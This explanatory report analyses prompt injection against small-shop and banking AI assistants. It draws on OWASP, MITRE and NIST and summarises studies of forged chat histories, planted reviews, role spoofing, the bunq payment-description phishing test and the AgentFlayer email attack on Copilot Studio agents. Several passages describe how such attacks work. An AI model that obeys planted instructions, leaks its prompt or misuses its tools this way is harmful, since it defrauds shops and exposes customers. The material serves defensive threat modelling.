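An attacker who plants text can do more harm than their own access would allow, because the text takes effect in someone else's session. An outsider who cannot look up a shopper's order may be able to reach it through the assistant when that shopper is logged in. NIST's examples of privacy attacks include a third party who uses indirect injection to extract a user's information from the context. A shop that lists its attackers should therefore consider what each could do with a victim's access as well as their own.

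### How OWASP, MITRE and NIST classify the attack

Companies often start their threat models from a published catalogue. The three best-known catalogues all include prompt injection, but they classify it by different criteria.

OWASP's *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection* defines the vulnerability as prompts altering a model's behaviour or output in unintended ways, even if people cannot see the text responsible. This definition requires neither an attacker nor a motive, so it would cover a customer who confuses the assistant by accident. SC Media reports that OWASP tied the term closely to jailbreaks in 2023 and distinguished direct from indirect injection more clearly in the 2025 edition.

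As Infosecurity Magazine describes OWASP's new edition, published in August 2026, prompt injection now covers input from a legitimate user or a malicious actor that changes the model's behaviour in ways the application's developer did not intend. This makes clear that the developer's intentions are what count, and it includes a customer's argument for an undeserved refund, which Nasr and colleagues' definition left out.

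Prompt injection kept first place in the new edition of OWASP's top ten, but it would not have made the list on recorded incidents alone. According to Respan's guide, OWASP collected 7,714 real incidents, 6,639 of them detailed enough to classify, but based only a quarter of the ranking on them and the rest on a vote among practitioners. OWASP says the count for injection is low because security teams work hard to stop it, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database.

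That may be right, but we would see the same low count if attacks were rarer than practitioners believe. The explanation also gives a small shop that has installed a plugin and done nothing else little reason to feel safe. A shop that wrongly refunds a kettle is unlikely to report it to a database of software vulnerabilities, so the count probably misses many of the small losses that matter here. First place is not a reliable measure of how likely an attack is.

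MITRE sorts prompt injections by route. Its entry *Direct* covers attacks by a user who wants either to misuse the model or to gain a foothold in the system behind it. Its entry *Indirect* covers prompts that arrive through a separate channel, such as a database or a website, where the adversary may also be targeting an unwitting user. MITRE also recognises triggered injections, which take effect after a user action or system event. At the shop, an instruction in a delivery note might do nothing until a member of staff asks an assistant to summarise the day's orders.

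Direct injection, like indirect injection, can endanger other people, although the entry for the direct form does not mention them. The fraudster who obtains a stranger's address uses direct injection, and an attacker who gains access to the shop's system can harm anyone whose details it holds.

NIST's report is the most useful of the three for writing a threat model, because it separates the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. It uses "direct prompting attack" for any attack by the system's main user. Direct prompt injection is the subset in which that user's instructions join more trusted ones, such as a system prompt. NIST lists four broad goals, and most of the shop's attackers fit one of them:

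- **Availability breakdown** disrupts the service for other people. The user who exhausts the shop's budget does this, perhaps without meaning to.
- **Integrity violation** makes the system work against its intended purpose, as an undeserved refund or a link to a fake site does.
- **Privacy compromise** exposes restricted information, such as a stranger's address or the shop's supplier prices.
- **Misuse enablement** gets around restrictions that the system's owner has placed on its use. The free Python program fits best here, and so does the pirate.

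Attackers' capabilities also depend on their role. A person in the chat has query access, which means they can send the model text and read its output. Someone who writes a review has resource control, which means they can change material that the model will read later. Insiders and suppliers may also control the model or its training data. Query access varies too, since some services let users adjust the randomness of the output or see the probability of each word. A shop's chat normally shows customers only the finished answer, which gives an attacker less information.

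OWASP (2026) maps the risks in its new edition to NIST's and MITRE's catalogues, so a company can move between them. NIST's page for its report lists a correction from April 2025 and an error NIST found in June 2025, but no newer edition.

### What researchers assume about the attacker

The OWASP and MITRE definitions apply regardless of how much the attacker knows, which NIST treats as a separate question. In a white-box attack, the attacker has full knowledge of the system, including the model's inner workings. In a black-box attack, they know little or nothing about the system and use the same interface as everyone else. Grey-box attacks fall in between, for example when an attacker knows a model's design but not its parameters, the numbers it learned in training. A fraudster who has practised on the shop's plugin is a grey-box attacker, though of a kind that NIST doesn't discuss.

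NIST considers white-box assumptions very strong and says researchers make them mainly to test a system against the worst case and to evaluate defences. It calls black-box attacks the most practical.

Liu and colleagues assume a white-box attacker when testing SecInfer, their defence that chooses among several answers. The attacker knows the model's parameters, the instruction it is carrying out and every detail of the defence, including the parameters of the model that judges the answers. But the attacker can change only the data, such as a web page or a review, not the system prompt or the instruction.

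In *PromptSleuth*, Wang, Zhang and Gu (2025) assume nearly the opposite. Their attacker is a "malicious customer" who at first knows only what any customer can see of the public interface and the assistant's refusals. The customer can send unlimited prompts, put any text into any field that users control, and adjust to each reply, but cannot see the system prompt, the model's parameters or the server code. Wang and colleagues compare this person to a social engineer who manipulates a clerk into breaking company rules.

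| | Attacker in SecInfer | Attacker in PromptSleuth | Refund fraudster at the shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows | Everything, including the defence | The public interface and refusals | The same, plus the returns policy and perhaps the plugin |
| Can write | The data that the model reads | Every field open to users | The chat, and text attached to their own order |
| Cannot touch | The system prompt or the instruction | The system prompt, stored memory or server code | The system prompt or server code |
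| Attempts | Enough to optimise the text | Unlimited | As many as the shop allows one customer |

A defence that withstands an attacker who knows everything should also withstand one who knows less but has the same access and goal. The developer then doesn't have to keep the defence secret, which would be hard with a plugin that anyone can install. The malicious customer is a better guide to the attacks a public product will face in its first week. Developers can also test for this attacker easily, since a tester needs only the chat window.

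Full knowledge matters less when the model is closed, meaning its provider does not release the parameters. Liu and colleagues used two attacks that use the model's internals to adjust the wording of the injected text. They could not run either against GPT-4o or GPT-4.1, so their main tests of those two models used only five kinds of handcrafted attack. Most attackers who target a shop that uses a closed model have the same limitation.

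However, closed models aren't entirely safe from white-box methods. NIST notes that text optimised against an open model sometimes also works on closed ones, so an attacker can optimise text on a downloaded model and try it in a shop's chat. If the shop's assistant runs on an open model, the attacker can download that same model and optimise against it directly, so the text doesn't have to work on a different model.

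The malicious-customer model doesn't match deployment perfectly either. Few shops have to accept unlimited prompts from one person, and a customer asking for a refund has already given a name and an order number. But products can also give customers more control than their developers realise. For example, if a plugin keeps the conversation history in the browser, a visitor can rewrite the assistant's messages. Wang and colleagues' assumption would cover this, since the history is then a field the user controls, but a developer who tests only the chat window would miss it.

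### Judging a product by the wrong attacker

The shop might reject an assistant because researchers with full access to the model's parameters broke its filter after a day of computation. But if the assistant only answers questions using public product pages, hardly anyone would go to that trouble, and the shop would be giving up a useful product for little reason.

The opposite mistake seems more dangerous. A shop might buy a defence because it resisted a white-box attack, and assume that it will also resist customers, who know less. But Liu and colleagues' attacker cannot change the instruction, whereas a customer in a shop's chat writes a large part of it. If the software treats the customer's message as the task, a defence that selects the answer best suited to the task could even favour the answer a dishonest customer wants. A white-box attacker is therefore not the worst case for every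 product, because a customer who knows less may control more of the input.

Liu and colleagues measured whether planted text could make a model do a different task, such as spotting spam, correcting grammar or printing the word "COMPROMISE". Success at these tasks is easy to check, which allows fair comparisons between defences, but a real attacker may want something much closer to the model's proper work. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their method is ineffective when the attacker's task is of the same type as the real one and has the same fixed set of possible answers. This would be the case if a competitor wanted a model to classify favourable reviews as unfavourable.

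PromptSleuth has a similar gap. It looks for an unauthorised task in the input, on the reasoning that attackers may change their wording but always want to add such a task. In one of its test cases, a model that should translate a text into Spanish instead prints a word the attacker chose, and the two tasks are easy to tell apart. But the shop assistant is authorised to issue refunds, so if a customer argues that an undamaged kettle deserves one, a detector that compares tasks would probably let the message through. The developer could permit refunds only for damaged goods, but the detector would then have to judge the customer's story, which the assistant also does poorly.

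A shop can avoid most of these errors by comparing its own threat model with the study's before looking at the attack success rate. If the study's attacker could write to different inputs or had a different goal, even a low rate is weak evidence about the shop's risk.

### Whether users can harm only themselves

One could argue that direct injection isn't a security problem at all, however often it succeeds:

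1. Only the user receives the output of their own session.
2. The session has only the user's own rights.
3. Therefore, a user who manipulates the assistant can harm only themselves.

This argument has some merit. Anyone can use their browser's developer tools to change the text of a bank's home page on their own screen, and nobody considers the bank insecure because of it. A customer who gets the shop's assistant to answer in a pirate's voice has done much the same. If the argument is right, the shop can concentrate on planted text and let customers play with the chat.

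The argument works best for an assistant that answers questions from public product pages, has no tools and stores nothing. A customer who manipulates it gets some odd text and learns nothing that isn't on the website. The argument also works fairly well for an assistant that looks up orders through the customer's own login, because the order system returns only that customer's orders, whatever the customer gets the model to request.

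Even in these cases, the conclusion doesn't quite follow, because a user can cost the shop money without receiving anyone else's data. A visitor who wants free Python programs opens no records and keeps the output to themselves, but the shop still pays. It is better to limit the argument to harm to other people and count the shop's bill and reputation separately. If we instead said that free programming exceeds the user's rights, almost no product would satisfy the second premise, because nearly every model will do something outside its purpose if someone asks in the right way.

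| Product | Output stays with the user | Only the user's rights | Who else is at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers from public pages, with no tools or storage | Yes | Yes | Nobody, apart from the shop's bill and reputation |
| Looks up orders through the customer's own login | Yes | Yes | The same |
| Looks up orders through one login for the whole shop | Yes | No | Other customers |
| Sends emails to any address | No | No | The recipients |
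| Issues refunds or makes offers | No | No | The shop |
| Saves conversations for later use | No | Perhaps | Later customers and staff |

Shared credentials are probably the easiest way to break the second premise without noticing. Giving the order tool one login that can read every order is simpler than passing on each customer's own login. But the order system then checks only whether the assistant may read order 4472, so a customer can use the tool's access to read orders they have no right to see. This is the confused deputy again, with a stranger's address in place of the billing file. Respan's guide describes a related fault, in which a tool that only needs to read data has a login that can also change and delete it.

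The model's context can contain information the customer has no right to see, such as staff notes or supplier prices added by the retrieval software. The customer may get the model to repeat this information without using any tool. NIST includes this among the aims of direct attacks, along with manipulating tools and getting the company's database to run the attacker's own commands. NIST's list implies that someone who attacks through their own session can harm others.

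If an assistant can send email, an attacker can use it to harm people outside the conversation. Suppose a shop lets its assistant email a copy of an answer to any address the customer gives. A fraudster can ask it to write that a parcel is waiting and that the recipient must pay a fee through a link, and then give a stranger's address. The stranger receives a message that really did come from the shop and cannot tell that a customer dictated it. A human agent with the same email account could make this mistake too, but the fraudster can ask the assistant hundreds of times in an evening.

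Commitments are harder to classify, because text alone can be an exercise of authority if the company has let the assistant speak for it. Suppose the car dealer's assistant in Wallace and colleagues' example agrees to sell a car for a dollar. Only the customer has seen the output, and no software has moved any money, but the customer can show the conversation to the dealer and demand the car. The dealer might well win the dispute, since nobody could seriously believe that price. A promise to accept a return after 40 days instead of 30 is much more plausible, and a shop would find it awkward to disown.

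Storing conversations can make the first premise false long after a conversation has ended. MITRE notes that the effects of an injection can persist throughout a session. According to Respan, the 2026 OWASP list warns that one injection can survive in a system's long-term memory and affect later sessions. The same can happen if the shop adds past conversations to the document store so that the assistant can learn from them. Even a shop that keeps conversations only for its records may use a model to summarise the week's complaints for the staff. That second model reads the customers' messages, so a direct injection in a chat can become an indirect one when the model writes the summary days later.

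## Developer-controlled, user-controlled and third-party inputs

When a customer's complaint appears in a summary for staff, the person now using the assistant is not the person who wrote the complaint. To judge what effect a piece of text could have, the shop needs to know who could have written it and whose conversation with the assistant it appears in.

### Who can write the text

Developer-controlled input is text in the context that only the application's developer or its staff can write or change. User-controlled input is text that the current user can write or change. Third-party input comes from someone who is neither the developer nor the current user. In the conversation about the damaged kettle, the system prompt is developer-controlled, the request for money is user-controlled, and the earlier customer's remark about a loose lid is third-party input.

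The same text can belong to different categories in different conversations. A customer's note to the driver is user-controlled when that customer opens the chat, but it is third-party input when an assistant used by staff reads it.

These definitions do not depend on roles, because a role does not show who wrote the text. If several people can write to the same text, the shop should classify it by the least trusted of them, because any of them could add an instruction.

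Knowing who can write a text isn't enough to tell whether a sentence in it is an attack. *Beyond Instruction Override* (Zhang, Bertran et al., 2026) suggests treating planted content as an attack if it is an attempt to influence a decision that its source isn't authorised to make. A reviewer is entitled to report a loose lid but has no say over the shop's refund period, so a sentence in the review claiming that the shop now accepts returns for a year would be an attack, even though it contains no command.

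Such attacks are harder to filter out than commands. In tests on five models, Zhang and colleagues planted text that interfered with the task already under way. Removing suspicious text cut the success rate of attacks on the task's objective to 2.4%, but 9.5% of attacks on the agent's observations and 12.1% of attacks on its record of the task's state still succeeded. Restricting which tools the agent could use lowered the success rate only from 17.0% to 15.4%. Most of the attacks kept to the expected tools and changed the values. At the shop, the agent would issue a refund as normal, but for the wrong amount.

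### The channels of the shop's assistant

The table applies these definitions to the kitchenware shop. The roles are the usual ones, though plugins vary.

| Channel | Who can write it | Usual role | Who is exposed | Does the text persist? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt and tool descriptions | The developer, often starting from a supplier's template | System | Every customer, and the shop | Until someone edits it |
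| Product description | The shop's staff, sometimes the manufacturer | System or tool | Customers who ask about the product | Until someone edits it |
| Reviews on the product page | Earlier customers | The same as the rest of the page | Later shoppers | Until someone deletes the review and the scraper runs again |
| Customer's message | The current customer | User | The shop, and anyone its tools can reach | For the conversation, or longer if the shop reuses it |
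| History kept on the server | The customer and the model, each for their own lines | User and assistant | The same | For the conversation, or longer if the shop reuses it |
| History kept in the browser | The current customer, for every line | Any role the plugin accepts | The same | As long as the browser keeps sending it |
| Customer's name in a template | The customer, when registering | System | The shop, and staff who use an assistant | As long as the account exists |
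| Delivery note | The customer who placed the order | Tool | The shop, and staff who use an assistant | As long as the order record exists |
| Uploaded file | The customer, or whoever sent it to them | User | The shop or the customer | For the conversation, or longer if the shop saves the file |
| Web search result | Whoever publishes the page | Tool | The customer who asked | Until the page changes |

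A customer's name inserted into a system prompt is user-controlled, but it is easy to misclassify as developer-controlled. Suppose the prompt begins "You are helping [name], a customer since [year]", and software fills in both gaps from the customer's account. The developer controls the rest of the sentence, but the customer typed the name and could have typed an instruction instead. Unlike a value in a parameterised query, which is kept separate from the command, the name is inserted before the model receives the prompt, so it arrives under the system label as part of the developer's instructions.

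An uploaded file is harder to classify as user-controlled or third-party input. A customer who wants a refund might upload an invoice as a PDF. They chose the file, but someone else may have written it, and it may contain white text on a white background that the customer cannot see. The shop is the victim if the customer forged the invoice, but the customer may be the victim if a stranger hid instructions in it. The shop often cannot tell from the file which of these happened, so its threat model should cover both.

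A product page that includes customer reviews is third-party input as a whole, even though the shop owns the page and its staff wrote most of it. The shop could classify the product description separately only if its software kept the description apart from the reviews, and the scrapers in most plugins don't do this.

### Histories that the visitor can rewrite

Kaya and colleagues (IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, 2026) examined seven plugins for WordPress, the most widely used system for building websites, and ten that work on any site. Eight of the plugins, running on about 8,000 sites, kept the conversation history in the browser and didn't check whether the visitor had altered it, so even the lines labelled as the assistant's are user-controlled.

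A visitor could therefore invent an earlier reply in which the assistant had agreed to a refund. Seven of the eight plugins also accepted invented system messages. The developer's real system prompt stayed in the context, but the invented messages had the same label, so the model could not reliably distinguish the shop's instructions from the visitor's.

The researchers tested this on 300 randomly chosen live sites that used the most popular plugin. When asked directly, 1% of the chatbots revealed their system prompt. A forged instruction in the system role raised this to 56%, and one in the assistant role raised it to 55%. Counting both methods, 219 of the 300 chatbots revealed their prompt.

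The researchers had no copies of the real prompts to compare, so they counted a reply as a leak if it had at least three sentences with typical features of a system prompt, such as commands addressed to the model. Chatbots could have made up such sentences, but probably most did not, because 76% of the extracted prompts contained more than four-fifths of a known template. A bigger problem is that the forged messages had both a higher role and more persuasive wording than the plain request, so the jump from 1% to about 55% can't be attributed to the higher role alone.

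An attacker who has the system prompt can see which rules to work around, although a leaked template reveals little that is secret. Four plugins already displayed the system prompt to visitors in plain text.

Kaya and colleagues reported the problem to the makers of all eight plugins in October 2024. By December, the maker of the most popular plugin had moved the conversation history to its server. The maker of the second most popular replied that some customers' workflows relied on modifying messages, and added a logged warning instead of a fix. The researchers reported no fix from the other six. By the researchers' site counts, the seven plugins still open to forgery ran on roughly 5,700 sites in April 2025.

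Moving the history to a server stops visitors from rewriting it, but other people may still have access. *Detectable Epistemic Attack Layers* (2026) lists a compromised database and a memory shared by several AI agents among the ways to alter stored conversations. A customer's lie about a cracked lid would pass an integrity check, which, the paper notes, confirms only that the text is what the system stored.

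### The same attack in different roles

To separate the effect of the role from that of the wording, Kaya and colleagues built a local copy of a plugin's main functions and set it up as a sales agent for Nalgene water bottles. They tested 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google with three system prompts. The "insecure" prompt gave the assistant its job but few limits. The "hardened" prompt also forbade unrelated tasks, and the "hardened-specific" prompt named coding as one of them. The first two prompts were based on templates common on live sites.

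The attacks were meant to extract the system prompt, make the assistant write Python code, and hijack its notification tool. The assistant was supposed to use this tool to notify one internal channel when a customer mentioned certain topics. The attacker tried to make it post a malicious link to a channel that the whole company could read.

For each goal, the researchers put essentially the same instructions in the system, assistant or user role and ran every combination ten times. Only OpenAI's five models accepted extra system messages, so their results give the fairest comparison of all three roles. The percentages below come from the averages in the study's results table.

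| Goal | System prompt | System role, 5 OpenAI models | Assistant role, 5 OpenAI models | User role, 5 OpenAI models | Assistant role, all 11 | User role, all 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extract the system prompt | Insecure | 54% | 34% | 12% | 41% | 28% |
| Extract the system prompt | Hardened | 60% | 26% | 0% | 38% | 0% |
| Extract the system prompt | Hardened-specific | 60% | 32% | 0% | 42% | 1% |
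| Write code | Insecure | 98% | 52% | 0% | 59% | 10% |
| Write code | Hardened | 62% | 22% | 0% | 38% | 0% |
| Write code | Hardened-specific | 24% | 0% | 0% | 15% | 0% |
| Hijack the tool | Insecure | 30% | 4% | 2% | 48% | 37% |
| Hijack the tool | Hardened | 40% | 34% | 0% | 67% | 38% |
| Hijack the tool | Hardened-specific | 60% | 36% | 2% | 71% | 37% |

Two of these user-role results differ from those in the study's text. Kaya and colleagues write that about 20% of coding attacks succeeded from the user role with the insecure prompt, but their table shows 11 successes in 110 runs, or 10%. They also write that tool hijacking from the user role succeeded in 20% to 100% of runs, depending on the provider, but the table shows 0% to 2% for OpenAI's models, 33% to 40% for Anthropic's and 100% for Google's.

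With the insecure prompt, OpenAI's models wrote code in 98% of runs when the instruction was in the system role and in none when it was in the user role. The models' training in the instruction hierarchy protects a shop that keeps visitors' words in the user role, but the shop loses much of that protection if its plugin accepts forged system messages. The researchers point out that changing a single token, the role label, is enough to move an attack outside the conditions that this training covers.

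Assigning roles correctly did much less to prevent tool hijacking, at least for some models. Google's three models misused the tool in every run even when the attacker had only the user role. Anthropic's average is misleading because Claude 3.5 Haiku misused the tool in every run and Claude Sonnet 4 in none. Stricter system prompts didn't help either, and attacks from the system role succeeded more often against OpenAI's models as the prompt became stricter. The stricter prompts told the model to stick to its job, which included sending notifications.

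These figures come from testing one attack wording for each goal, which the researchers chose from five after trying them on some of the models. The percentages are also rough because they are based on ten runs per model. A few smaller tests with other wordings gave similar results, so the effect of the role is probably real, but the exact rates could easily change with a different attack.

### Text from other customers and the wider web

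Plugins rarely put reviews in the low-ranked tool role. Seven insert scraped text in the system role, four in the assistant role and three in the user role.

In the sample of 100 online shops, 41 let customers post reviews or comments and 36 showed them on product pages. The 13 chatbots that repeated details from reviews were therefore more than a third of the 36 that could have done so. Kaya and colleagues also mention guest posts, community pages and social media feeds as sources of third-party content.

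They planted a malicious review in their own copy of the water-bottle shop. It contained instructions for the assistant to search the web for a competing brand, Hydro Flask, and show links to it. An ordinary user then asked about the bottle, and the attack counted as successful only if the assistant ran that search and displayed the links. The ranges below cover all three system prompts, with and without tags marking the retrieved text as data.

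| Where the software put the retrieved text | Models | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Added to the end of the system prompt | All 11 | 28% to 41% |
| In a separate system message | 5 from OpenAI | 2% to 38% |
| In the user role | All 11 | 24% to 38% |
| In the assistant role | All 11 | 10% to 21% |
| In the tool role | All 11 | 6% to 13% |

The tool role was the safest place for the review, but a shop that put it there would still have advertised a competitor in a noticeable share of conversations. Some of the more capable models were also the most vulnerable when the plugin added the review to the system prompt. OpenAI's o4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4 followed the planted instruction in at least seven of ten runs in every setting, whereas GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku never did. The researchers attribute this to stronger models being better at following the system prompt. If so, a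 shop whose plugin puts reviews in the system prompt could become less safe by upgrading its model.

An assistant with a search tool also reads text that was not written with the shop in mind. In April 2025, Kaya and colleagues found 43 chatbots that used the most popular plugin and had web search switched on. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) collected instructions to AI systems that were already on live web pages. One instruction was for any AI that drafts a job application from the page to declare that it is a bot, presumably because an employer was tired of automated applications. Another was to email the AI's prompt data, together with a limerick about cheese. An assistant that obeyed either instruction would confuse the shop's customers, even though neither writer was attacking the shop.

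### Tests on newer models

The models in these experiments date from 2024 and 2025, and providers have since trained their models more heavily against injection. In *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs*, Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on a related problem. The attacker's text stayed inside a tool result, and the attacker could not change a role label, but the text imitated both the style of a user's request and the formatting that marks the start of a user's message.

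Researchers compared how often a model carried out a malicious task when the real user requested it and when the request was planted in a tool result. On one part of AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 complied with 49.8% of the user's requests and 47.8% of the planted ones. The rates for Claude Opus 5 were 28.6% and 29.7%. For six models, the planted requests were between 63% and 104% as effective as the user's own. In a simpler test with ordinary tasks such as forwarding an email, the attack worked more than 95% of the time on every model except Gemini 3.1 Pro, where the rate was 72.5%.

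These rates are far higher than the ones in developers' system cards, but the tests measured different things. Edelman and colleagues tested whether a model mistakes a stranger's text for the user's, and they let the attacker insert any characters. Real tools can remove or alter the characters that imitate message formatting, and some chatbot plugins do. The results are best read as a warning about products that leave those characters intact.

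Role confusion also seems to help explain why only some attacks succeed. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) examined 626 jailbreak attempts in which the user's text imitated the model's own reasoning. The more strongly the model's internal state represented the text as the model's own reasoning, the more often the attack worked.

Edelman and colleagues built a detector that compares the role a model appears to attribute to a passage with the passage's true role, which is always available to the software. It caught nearly all of their attacks. But if a review makes a false claim about refunds without posing as the user, the detector has no mismatch to detect. The model may correctly identify the review as tool output and still treat the claim as true.

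### A two-cent transfer at bunq

*How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant* (Vissers and Van hamme, 2026) describes a test in which third-party text reached another customer through the assistant in the app of bunq, a Dutch online bank with more than 20 million customers. Vissers and Van hamme published it in April 2026 for Blue41, a firm that sells monitoring for AI agents.

The attacker in the test sent €0.02 to another customer and put an instruction in the transfer description. Nothing happened until the recipient opened the app and asked a routine question, such as what their recent transactions were. The assistant fetched the transactions, and the model read the description along with the amounts and dates. The reply contained a phishing message that looked like a request from the bank to log in again. Because the assistant had access to the account, the message could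 mention the recipient's real transactions.

The attacker had no access to the recipient's phone, password or chat. Any bank customer can send another a few words in a payment description, and people have long used these descriptions to say what a payment is for. They became dangerous when the bank added an AI assistant that read them. Someone reading the same words in an ordinary list of payments would know that the sender had written them, but the assistant repeated the attacker's message as if it came from the bank.

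Bunq had filters. According to Vissers and Van hamme, a filter caught a crude version of the attack with high confidence but missed a version that resembled ordinary transaction data. Blue41 and the bank discussed several changes, including passing fewer transaction fields to the model and restricting links in its answers. Together, they then confirmed that the changes the bank made had solved the problem.

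All these details come from Blue41, whose conclusion that filters are not enough without monitoring is also an argument for buying its product. A later version of the case study leaves out the bank's name and ends with an offer of the firm's services. Neither version names the model or gives the number of attempts, so the case is good evidence that the attack was possible but doesn't show how reliably it worked. The case study also doesn't describe any harm to a real customer.

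The case also shows why deleting conversations gives only partial protection. When bunq introduced its assistant, Finn, Tweakers' *Bunq introduceert AI-chatbot Finn voor beantwoorden vragen over financiën* reported that Finn would have no memory of a conversation after it ended and that the bank kept data for 30 days to detect abuse. The lack of memory limits how long a direct injection can affect the assistant. But a transfer's description stays in the account history, and the assistant will fetch it again the next time a question requires it.

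Customers may be inclined to believe such a message. *Irish users trust bank-built AI nearly twice as much as generic chatbots* (2026) reports a survey by bunq, which has reason to publicise the finding because it promotes its own assistant. If the finding is right, that trust also extends to text that a stranger has planted.

Positive Security's *Banking AI XSS* (2026) describes a similar weakness in the AI assistant of another bank, which the testers use for their own business but don't name. The assistant sometimes displayed text as working web-page code, so planted text could run in the customer's logged-in session. The testers delivered the text through an invoice with invisible writing and through the references of two one-cent transfers. A payment reference at that bank could hold only 140 characters from a limited alphabet, but the testers got round both limits with the model's help.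 In the recorded transfer demonstration, the user's question repeated some of the planted instructions, so the recording doesn't quite show that the transfers would have worked alone.

The bank fixed the problem two days after Positive Security reported it in July 2026. It had first classified the weakness as able to affect only the person typing. That is true of text entered in the chat window, but anyone can send the same text in a payment.

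### Developer-controlled text that other people can change

Text is developer-controlled only if nobody else can change it, and this is less often true than it seems. The kettle's description, for example, may come from the manufacturer's product feed, and a translation agency may be able to edit the French version. The manufacturer and the agency are third parties, even if the text appears under the shop's name. A shop that has learned to distrust reviews and payment references may still trust this text as its own.

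The system prompt often has an outside writer too. Of the prompts that Kaya and colleagues extracted from live chatbots, 31% were exact copies of a known template, usually one offered by the plugin's maker. Most of the others had small changes, such as the shop's address or a name for the chatbot. Copying a template is sensible for a small shop, whose owner probably knows less about prompts than the plugin's maker. But a careless or dishonest line in one template can end up in many shops' system prompts, where it has the highest authority of any input to the model.

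Ready-made extensions can create the same problem on a larger scale. An agent skill is a folder of written instructions, often with small programs, that a developer installs to teach an AI agent a task. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Towards Secure Agent Skills* that an agent treats a skill's instructions as though they came from its operator, and that a single approval gives the skill lasting permissions. The main marketplaces require no security review. In February 2026, attackers compromised at least 1,184 skills in one of these marketplaces to steal passwords and other credentials.

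These attacks mostly targeted programmers' computers, so they provide little evidence of how often customer-service assistants are affected. But a developer who adds a "returns policy" skill to a shop's assistant would be taking the same risk. Li and colleagues consider skills harder to defend than web pages or reviews, because a skill consists of instructions, so a defence can't work by separating instructions from data. A filter that looks for commands would also flag every legitimate skill.

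Developer-controlled text can harm customers even when nobody has tampered with it. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (2026) studies assistants whose owners have secretly told them to steer vulnerable customers in the company's interest. This is not prompt injection, but it may look much the same to customers, who cannot see the instructions in either case.

### Logs, reach and traceability

An injection typed into the chat window is usually the easiest to investigate. It affects one conversation unless the assistant's tools or stored data spread its effects, and the log contains both the customer's words and the reply. The shop can also trace a refund claim through the associated order.

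A forged history also affects only one conversation, but the shop owner may not know it happened. Kaya and colleagues found that none of the eight vulnerable plugins showed forged messages in the owner's dashboard. The dashboards displayed the assistant's original greeting even when the visitor had replaced it, so the owner would see a short, ordinary conversation with a strange answer at the end. With three of the plugins, an owner could find the forged messages in the model provider's log, but only if they knew to look there.

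A planted review reaches more people and lasts longer. Of the 15 plugins that scraped third-party text, 13 do not show the owner what they retrieved. With those 13, an owner who hears about a suspicious link would have to search the shop's pages for a sentence that may not look like an instruction. Even if the owner finds it, the reviewer's account may have only a made-up name and a throwaway email address.

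The transfer at bunq reached only its recipient, but the attacker could choose that recipient and could send the same two cents to thousands of others for very little money. The transfer's description persists, as a review does. Unlike most reviews, it comes with the sender's account number, and a bank normally has to know who its customers are. A fraudster could use a stolen account, so the number may not identify the attacker, but it gives the bank a starting point for an investigation.

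Changes to developer-controlled text have the widest reach because they can affect every customer at once. They should also be the easiest to trace, if the shop records who edited the system prompt and when. A shop that pastes in a supplier's template and keeps no earlier version cannot tell whether the prompt has changed since last month or who changed it.

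## How much skill an attack needs

An attacker needs some knowledge of how websites exchange data to rewrite a conversation history that a plugin keeps in the browser, but almost no technical knowledge to send a stranger two cents with a message attached. Both methods can put the attacker's words in front of the model, so a shop that assesses only how much damage an attack could do won't know how many people are able to try it.

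### Intent, aptitude, resources and access

People who claim that anyone can hack a chatbot tend to conflate four separate things: intent (what a person wants to happen), aptitude (what they know how to do), resources such as time and money, and access to the text the assistant reads.

People can have aptitude, intent to do harm, access or resources without having the others. A security engineer who makes a shop's AI assistant talk like a pirate has aptitude but no wish to do harm. A fraudster may badly want a refund and know nothing about computers. An employee who edits product pages needs no special knowledge to put an instruction in front of the model, because the job provides the access. Resources can make up for missing aptitude, since someone who cannot write an attack program may be able to buy one.

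A low-skill attacker is someone with harmful intent but no technical training, who attacks by asking, copying or retrying in ordinary language. The definition limits only skill, so the attacker may still have a whole weekend to spend or a customer account with years of orders.

A low-skill attacker who copies prompts resembles an older figure in computer security, the script kiddie, who breaks into systems by running programs that other people wrote. Script kiddies usually cannot repair a program that fails, but an attacker whose copied prompt fails can at least read it and try changing a sentence. However, a prompt may work once and fail the next time, whereas a program written for a particular flaw tends to work on every computer that still has the flaw.

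Skilled criminals still look down on people who depend on tools they don't understand. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans* (2026) reports that "vibe coding" (having AI write one's software) is an insult in elite sections of criminal forums.

### A scale of skill

| Level | What the attacker does | What they need to know |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Asks plainly for what they want | How to use the chat |
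| 2 | Copies a prompt that someone else published | Where to find one |
| 3 | Rewords the request and tries again | How to read a refusal and guess what might change it |
| 4 | Alters network requests or email fields | How browsers, servers or mail systems exchange data |
| 5 | Searches for attacks automatically | How to write or run a program that generates and scores attempts |

A low-skill attacker works at the first three levels. The scale describes the skill an attack requires, which can fall over time. The first person to forge a plugin's conversation history has to study the messages the plugin sends. If that person shares a program that does the forging, everyone else only has to run it.

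An attack at a higher level doesn't necessarily do more harm. In December 2025, the security company Tenable demonstrated an attack on a travel assistant made with Copilot Studio, Microsoft's product for building AI agents without programming. The assistant had a tool that could edit prices, so a simple request was enough to change a trip's price from $1,000 to $0. The attack was at the bottom of the scale, with "no hacking skills required".

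### What professional testers did to support agents

Zenity Labs' *AgentFlayer* describes an attack from 2025 that took more patience. Zenity built a smaller copy of a customer-service agent that the consultancy McKinsey had made with Copilot Studio and Microsoft had shown in a promotional video. Like the original, the copy responded to every email it received, whoever sent it, so the attack didn't need an employee to click on anything. The researchers first emailed the agent to get the names of its documents and tools. They used those names in later emails to ask for the contents, and the agent sent back a whole file of account owners and then dozens of customer records.

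SC Media stressed that the researchers had only sent emails and had not altered any code, so an ordinary customer could have sent each message. The skill lay in knowing that such an agent has named documents and tools, and that asking for the names first would help. A low-skill attacker might discover this by trial and error, but probably more slowly. Potential targets were easy to find. *Pwn the Enterprise*, a newsletter on the same research, mentions more than 3,500 Copilot Studio agents that the researchers found on the internet, though not all of them were necessarily vulnerable.

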